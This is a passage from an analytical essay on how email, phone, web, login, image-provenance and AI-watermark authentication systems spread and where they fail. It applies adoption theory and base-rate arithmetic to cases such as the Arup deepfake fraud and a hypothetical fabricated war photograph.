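California takes a different approach by regulating the websites that distribute generators. From January 2027, these sites may not knowingly offer a system that fails to add the hidden mark. The rule could make unmarked generators harder to find, but it doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded, and the state may struggle to enforce it against websites abroad.

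The laws also do little to stop people who intend to deceive. A fraudster will not add a visible label, and the EU's labelling duty does not cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Suppose AI generators produce 1,000 realistic pictures, 20 of them meant to deceive, and the people behind those 20 avoid or remove the marks. If all the others carry marks, 98% of the pictures are marked, but none of the harmful ones are.

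High coverage could even make those 20 pictures more believable. In the labelling experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, people who saw labels on some AI pictures were more likely to believe a false claim when its AI picture had no label. If companies mark ordinary AI pictures more reliably, viewers have more reason to assume that an unmarked picture is real.

Marks are more useful when the person who makes a picture or clip has nothing to hide but somebody later misuses it. A comedian might use a mainstream generator to make a parody of a minister's speech, and a stranger might cut off the caption and repost the clip as news. The stranger may not know about the watermark or how to remove it. A platform that can read the watermark could label the clip even if the caption and the signed record are gone.

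## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Email, phone calls, websites, logins, photographs and AI output now each have a system that lets software check a source or a mark instead of judging the content. The coverage figures in the table measure different things, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| System | Who signs or marks | Who checks | What happens on failure | Who pushed adoption | Coverage | Attackers' next step |
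|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMARC | Sending domain | Mailbox provider | Nothing, spam folder or refusal, depending on the domain's policy | Google, Yahoo and Microsoft; the US government for its agencies | About 46% of the top million domains publish a record, 22% enforce one | Display names, lookalike domains, hijacked mailboxes |
| STIR/SHAKEN | Caller's phone company | Recipient's phone company | The call usually still connects | US Congress and the FCC | 55% of calls arrive signed | Real numbers, and phone companies that vouch too easily |
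| HTTPS | Website | Browser | A warning replaces the page | Browser makers, helped by free certificates | 95–99% of Chrome page loads | Certificates for lookalike domains |
| Passkeys | User's device | Website | The login fails, but most sites still accept a password | Nobody, apart from a few companies with deadlines | 36% of accounts at companies in an industry index | Passwords, stolen session tokens, help desks |
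| C2PA | Camera, generator or editing program | Viewer's software or a platform | Usually nothing | A voluntary industry coalition | 0.22% of images on mostly news sites | Removing the record, or getting a false one signed |
| AI marks | AI generator | Platform or public detector | Nothing, if the mark is missing | The EU and California | Platforms labelled 14–67% of test posts in March 2026, before the laws applied | Generators that add no mark |

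A valid signature suggests that an email is genuine, whereas a watermark shows that AI made a picture, so a forger wants the signature but not the watermark. C2PA records serve both purposes, since cameras and image generators can both write them.

Only HTTPS combines nearly complete coverage with a verifier that stops people by default. The high coverage makes it practical to stop them.

### What a missing signature tells the verifier

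Suppose 1% of items are fake, no fake has a valid signature, and 90% of genuine items do. Of 10,000 items, 100 are fake and 9,900 are genuine. All 100 fakes and 990 of the genuine items lack a valid signature. The chance that an item without one is fake is therefore 100 in 1,090, or about 9%.

In general, if π is the share of items that are fake and s is the share of genuine items that arrive signed, then

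P(fake | unsigned) = π / (π + (1 − π)(1 − s))

The top of the fraction is the share of all items that are fake, and the bottom is the share that are unsigned, whether fake or genuine. With π at 1%, the formula gives:

| Genuine items that arrive signed (s) | Unsigned genuine items, out of 9,900 | Chance that an unsigned item is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22% | 9,878 | 1% |
| 90% | 990 | 9% |
| 99% | 99 | 50% |
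| 99.9% | 10 | 91% |

The 0.22% in the top row is the share of images in IPTC's crawl that had C2PA records. At that level, an unsigned picture is about as likely to be fake as any other picture. Even at 90% coverage, which would take an enormous effort from camera makers, publishers and platforms, about ten out of eleven unsigned pictures would still be genuine.

An unsigned item is more likely to be fake than genuine only when fakes outnumber unsigned genuine items. The rarer fakes are, the higher coverage (the share of genuine items that are signed) has to be. Coverage must exceed about 99% if one item in 100 is fake, and about 99.9% if one in 1,000 is fake.

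Trammell (2018) explains in *Optional Security Is Not An Option*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, that when coverage is too low, a check's false alarms can far outnumber the attacks it stops. People then have a strong incentive to turn it off, especially when they cannot fix the mistakes behind the alarms. Browser makers kept some HTTPS warnings mild for years because so many honest sites had faulty settings.

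### Signatures lost on the way

Coverage counts only the signatures that arrive. If a share a of genuine items starts out signed, and each of k later systems keeps the signature with probability r, then

s = a × rᵏ

Suppose every camera signed its photographs, and each photograph then passed through three systems that each kept 99% of signatures. About 97% of the photographs would arrive signed. If 1% of all pictures were fakes, which never had signatures, an unsigned picture would have only about a 25% chance of being fake, because most unsigned pictures would be genuine photographs that had lost their signatures.

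Phone calls show the effect, since older networks that drop signatures are part of the reason why only 55% of calls arrive signed.

The formula also assumes that forgers cannot get valid signatures, but robocallers can get them. In the August 2026 estimate, robocalls made up about 3.5% of the calls that arrived without a signature or a reported attestation level. If none of the robocalls had been signed, that share would have been about 6%.

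### How one domain can escape the problem

*Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) described this trap nine years before DMARC was published as an RFC. Suppose Bob receives an unsigned email in Alice's name. If he knows that Alice signs all her email, he can reject it. Otherwise, he must either accept unsigned email, which defeats the purpose of signatures, or reject it, which cuts him off from everyone who has not adopted them.

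Their solution was to have each domain announce in DNS that it authenticates its messages. Receivers could then safely reject unauthenticated messages in that domain's name and still accept them from domains that had made no such announcement.

A DMARC policy is an announcement of this kind. The receiver only needs to know how much of that domain's mail is authenticated. If 99.9% of the genuine mail from example.com passes and 1% of the mail sent in its name is forged, a message that fails the check is 91% likely to be a forgery, even if most other domains don't authenticate their mail.

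Ozment and Schechter wanted to protect such announcements with DNSSEC, which signs DNS entries so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. But they recognised that email records would be useful even without it, because anyone on the internet can forge an email, while an attacker who wants to hide a DNS record has to intercept the lookup or break into a server.

C2PA does not appear to have an equivalent. Its trust list shows which signers a verifier should accept, and IPTC's list shows which of them are news publishers, but neither list shows which signers sign everything they publish. A newspaper could easily make that promise. Knowing when to apply it is harder, because an email displays a sender's domain that the receiver can look up, while a photograph without its C2PA record does not identify its source. Software cannot determine whether the picture came from the newspaper, a passer-by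 or an image generator, so it cannot determine whose promise to check.

The promise could work where something else identifies the publisher. For example, a social platform could refuse unsigned pictures from the newspaper's own account, which would help if someone hijacked the account. But if a forger posts a picture with the newspaper's logo from another account, the platform has to recognise the logo, which again requires inspecting the content. No publisher's promise covers a picture that supposedly came from an anonymous witness.

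Storing the manifest online and putting its reference number in a watermark can recover lost records and so raise s, but the verifier still doesn't know which pictures should have had a record.

### Why some protocols spread

In Ozment and Schechter's model, people adopt a security technology when its benefit to them exceeds its cost, and the benefit grows as others adopt it. They represent the benefit with the curve

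B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), where Q = eᴹ − 1

Here x is the share of people who have adopted the technology, and M is the benefit to each person once everyone has. If M is 2 and adoption costs 1.5, the benefit exceeds the cost only after 54% of people have adopted. Nobody wants to go first, although everyone would gain if all adopted together. If the cost falls to 0.5, the tipping point drops to 10%.

Authentication is harder to start because receivers who reject unauthenticated messages lose contact with everyone who has not adopted it. They lose the most contact at the beginning, when the fewest senders have adopted it.

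The researchers suggest several ways to get past the tipping point, such as requiring some users to adopt the technology, subsidising its cost, or bundling it with something people already want. In 2006 HTTPS had only the first of these. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use it, but a certificate cost between $20 and almost $1,000. The web had fewer than 300,000 certificates, while .com alone had 40 million domain names.

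Let's Encrypt later made certificates free, and browser makers reserved useful features for secure pages. In the talk *Inside "MOAR TLS"*, Google product manager Emily Schechter (2017) described a project at the company that looked for and removed the remaining obstacles to HTTPS. Trammell also credits Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about surveillance, which gave engineers across the industry a reason to act together.

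DNSSEC was a harder test of the theory. Ozment and Schechter expected a partial US mandate, subsidised software and bundling to bring widespread adoption, although they did not predict how fast. About a decade later, according to Trammell, only around 1% of .com, .net and .org domains were properly signed. Adoption tended to be much higher under top-level domains that paid owners for correct signatures. This fits the theory's prediction that incentives matter, but the incentives Ozment and Schechter had counted on were too weak.

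In *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, Thaler and Aboba (2008) looked at earlier internet technologies and found that successful protocols usually meet a real need and benefit early adopters even if the rest of the internet doesn't change. Technical quality makes little difference at first, but it helps if the people who have to make a change are the ones who gain from it, and if few organisations have to cooperate.

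Network address translation, which lets many devices share one internet address, met all these conditions. A household or company could install it without needing others to do the same, and benefit immediately. Multicast between networks, which sends one stream to many receivers, did not meet them all and never became widespread. Every router between the sender and a receiver had to support it, but the main benefit went to the applications.

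### Testing the theory on these cases

HTTPS resembles address translation. Browsers already supported it, so a site owner could switch it on without waiting for anyone else.

C2PA looks more like multicast, because every program and platform that handles a picture has to keep the record, and most of them gain little from it. Thaler and Aboba would allow five to ten years before judging a protocol a failure, and C2PA began only in 2021. They also suggest narrowing a protocol's purpose to one where it can succeed more easily, which for C2PA might mean pictures that newsrooms receive directly from photographers.

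Call signing and AI marks have a different incentive problem, because the company that adds the signature or mark mostly protects other companies' customers. The theory predicts little voluntary adoption, and legislators did have to require both.

DMARC fits the theory if we separate publishing a record from enforcing it. Publishing takes little effort, and many more domains publish a record than enforce one. Enforcement is riskier for the domain owner, and some of the benefit goes to strangers.

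Neither paper treats a gatekeeper that can refuse traffic as a separate condition, though both discuss mandates and outside incentives. These cases suggest that gatekeepers matter a great deal, but also that people do only what the gatekeeper enforces. Gmail required a DMARC record, and senders responded with `p=none`, which asks receivers to take no action on mail that fails the check. Trammell describes similar caution in internet routing, where about 15% of the core networks checked whether a route came from its rightful owner, and two thirds of those gave failing routes a lower priority instead of rejecting them.

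Refusing unauthenticated traffic is also risky when many senders don't yet authenticate. Chrome waited until few public sites lacked HTTPS, but the FCC has proposed blocking unauthenticated calls while nearly half of calls still arrive unsigned. FCC rules already require companies that block calls to make all reasonable efforts to let calls from emergency services through, so a general block would need exceptions too.

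Passkeys don't fit the theory well. A website can start offering them on its own, browsers already support them, and both the site and its users benefit immediately. Yet most logins still use something else, probably because passwords still work. A shop that refused passwords would turn away customers, whereas Google could require its own employees to use security keys.

The theory also explains why a protocol is adopted better than how well it protects its users. WEP, the first encryption system for Wi-Fi, used cryptography badly but spread widely because each network could adopt it alone and there was no alternative. Thaler and Aboba observe that security flaws rarely slow a protocol's adoption at first, since attackers often ignore it until it is common. We can't tell whether a protocol would stop a particular attack just from how widely it is used.

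### The Arup fraud, channel by channel

According to police cited by the South China Morning Post, the deepfake fraud against Arup began in mid-January 2024, when someone posing as the company's chief financial officer in Britain messaged an employee in the Hong Kong finance department. The group video call came after this message.

The fraudsters had recorded the call in advance, using public video clips and recordings of the finance chief's voice. The Hong Kong government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a written reply to a legislator, states that the employee had no real interaction with the person giving the instructions. The fake finance chief ended the meeting on a pretext, and the fraudsters sent further instructions by instant message. The employee made 15 transfers to five accounts within a week.

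The scammers supported their story by also contacting Hong Kong staff through WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls, according to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*.

DMARC might have stopped the opening email, but only if the fraudsters had used Arup's exact domain and Arup had enforced a policy. The published accounts do not give the sender's address. Signed caller ID does not cover WhatsApp or video meetings, so it would not have helped even if Hong Kong had used the US system.

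Passkeys would not have helped either, because the fraudsters did not need to log in as anyone. In the World Economic Forum's *'This happens more frequently than people realize'* (2025), Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, says the fraudsters compromised none of the company's systems. A meeting service that admitted only people logged in to company accounts might have kept them out, if the employee had insisted on using it.

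A provenance record could not practically have reached the employee through the video call. A watermark might have survived, but the fraudsters had no reason to use a tool that added one, and the meeting software would have had to check for it.

Hong Kong police advise people to ask a caller to turn their head and to watch for distortions. This would probably have exposed a recording, which could not respond, but it is less reliable against live deepfakes. After the fraud, Greig tried to make one of himself with open-source software, which took about 45 minutes. The result was not very convincing, but the tools have improved since.

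The police also recommend confirming payment requests by telephone. The transfers averaged about $1.7 million, so if they were of similar size, even a call after the first transfer could have saved nearly $24 million.

Fraudsters try to prevent such calls. *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a US indictment over a scheme that allegedly took more than $129 million between 2024 and 2026. Prosecutors say the conspirators used AI to imitate chief executives on calls, then told employees to contact lawyers, whom they also impersonated. One defendant allegedly kept a script with lines to discourage victims from discussing the calls with colleagues.

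A payment system that holds transfers until someone has made the verification call still works when an employee believes the fraudster's story. It can block the fraud without detecting a fake email, voice or face, because every version ends with a transfer.

### A fabricated photograph of a war

Suppose an air strike hits a school, and an anonymous account then posts an AI-generated picture of a missile launcher in the playground. The caption says a local resident took the photograph.

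Training readers to spot fakes would not help much, because a forger can generate many pictures and choose the most convincing. Authenticating the account would show who controls it, but not whether the launcher was there.

An AI mark could help if the forger had used a mainstream generator and left the mark in place. In Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Shows Netanyahu In Front Of Whiteboard Plan Involving "SPAIN"* (2026), fact-checkers used an online tool that attributed a supposed photograph of the Israeli prime minister to OpenAI's software. They also found no matching reports from established news outlets. If a forger used an open model and added no mark, fact-checkers would have only the absence of such reports as evidence, which is hard to use in the first hour after a strike.

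Readers could infer almost nothing from the missing provenance record, because few pictures carry one today. A newspaper could still demand a signed original before publishing the picture. That would keep out most fakes, although someone could use a signing camera to photograph a fake on a screen. It would also exclude a genuine picture from a resident whose older phone can't sign it, unless the newspaper could confirm the picture in another way.

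The platform could limit the picture's reach, investigate the account and use fingerprints to find copies after someone had identified the fake. It would have to act quickly. Young and colleagues warn that attackers could overload a verification service just before a disinformation campaign, so that people could not check the pictures when they most needed to.

None of the four strategies would reliably stop this picture. Together they could keep it out of careful newspapers and slow its spread, but the forger doesn't need to fool everyone. The Arup fraud, by contrast, depended on one company's payments.

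Signing is more useful for defending a real photograph. On 28 February 2026, US strikes hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) uses the case to discuss how generative AI lets every side cast doubt on documented events. A signed photograph of such a strike, with trustworthy evidence of when it was taken, would be harder to dismiss as AI-generated, though it would not prove who fired the missile.

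### Where the email analogy breaks

DMARC works partly because each email goes to particular recipients, and their mailbox provider can refuse it before they see it. Berezin points out that email has no fallback when a provider rejects a message. But if a single platform such as Instagram rejected all unsigned pictures, its users would still see them through X, WhatsApp or a friend's screenshot.

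Email also usually reaches the recipient unchanged. Mailing lists are the main exception, and their messages often fail DMARC. Pictures usually change as they spread, because strangers crop, caption and repost them, and platforms compress them each time.

Mailing list operators resorted to putting their own domain in the From line, so that a message is authenticated as coming from the list. A newspaper does something similar when it replaces a picture's earlier provenance records with its own signature. In both cases the recipient can check which organisation handled the item last, but has to trust that organisation about who the original author was. This may be the most workable form of signing for media, because the signature has to survive only from the newspaper to the reader.

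A mailbox provider also has a simpler job, since whether a domain's owner authorised a message is a yes-or-no question. A reader who sees a war photograph wants to know what happened, and knowing who posted it may not help much. The line between real and fake is also becoming less clear. Young and colleagues expect most media to become a mixture of authentic and synthetic material, so a verifier will often have to show which parts of a picture someone changed and let the viewer decide whether the changes matter.

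Signatures on pictures also have to stay verifiable for years, whereas a server checks an email's signature within seconds of receiving the email and seldom needs to check it again.

The analogy holds better where one organisation receives the pictures and can refuse them. For example, an insurer could require customers to photograph car damage with an app that signs each picture and sends it directly to the company. The insurer would expect every picture to be signed, just as a mail receiver expects messages from a domain that enforces DMARC to pass authentication. It could ask for a new photograph if the signature was missing, and send an inspector if the customer had no suitable phone. It would still have to watch for customers who photographed an image on a screen.
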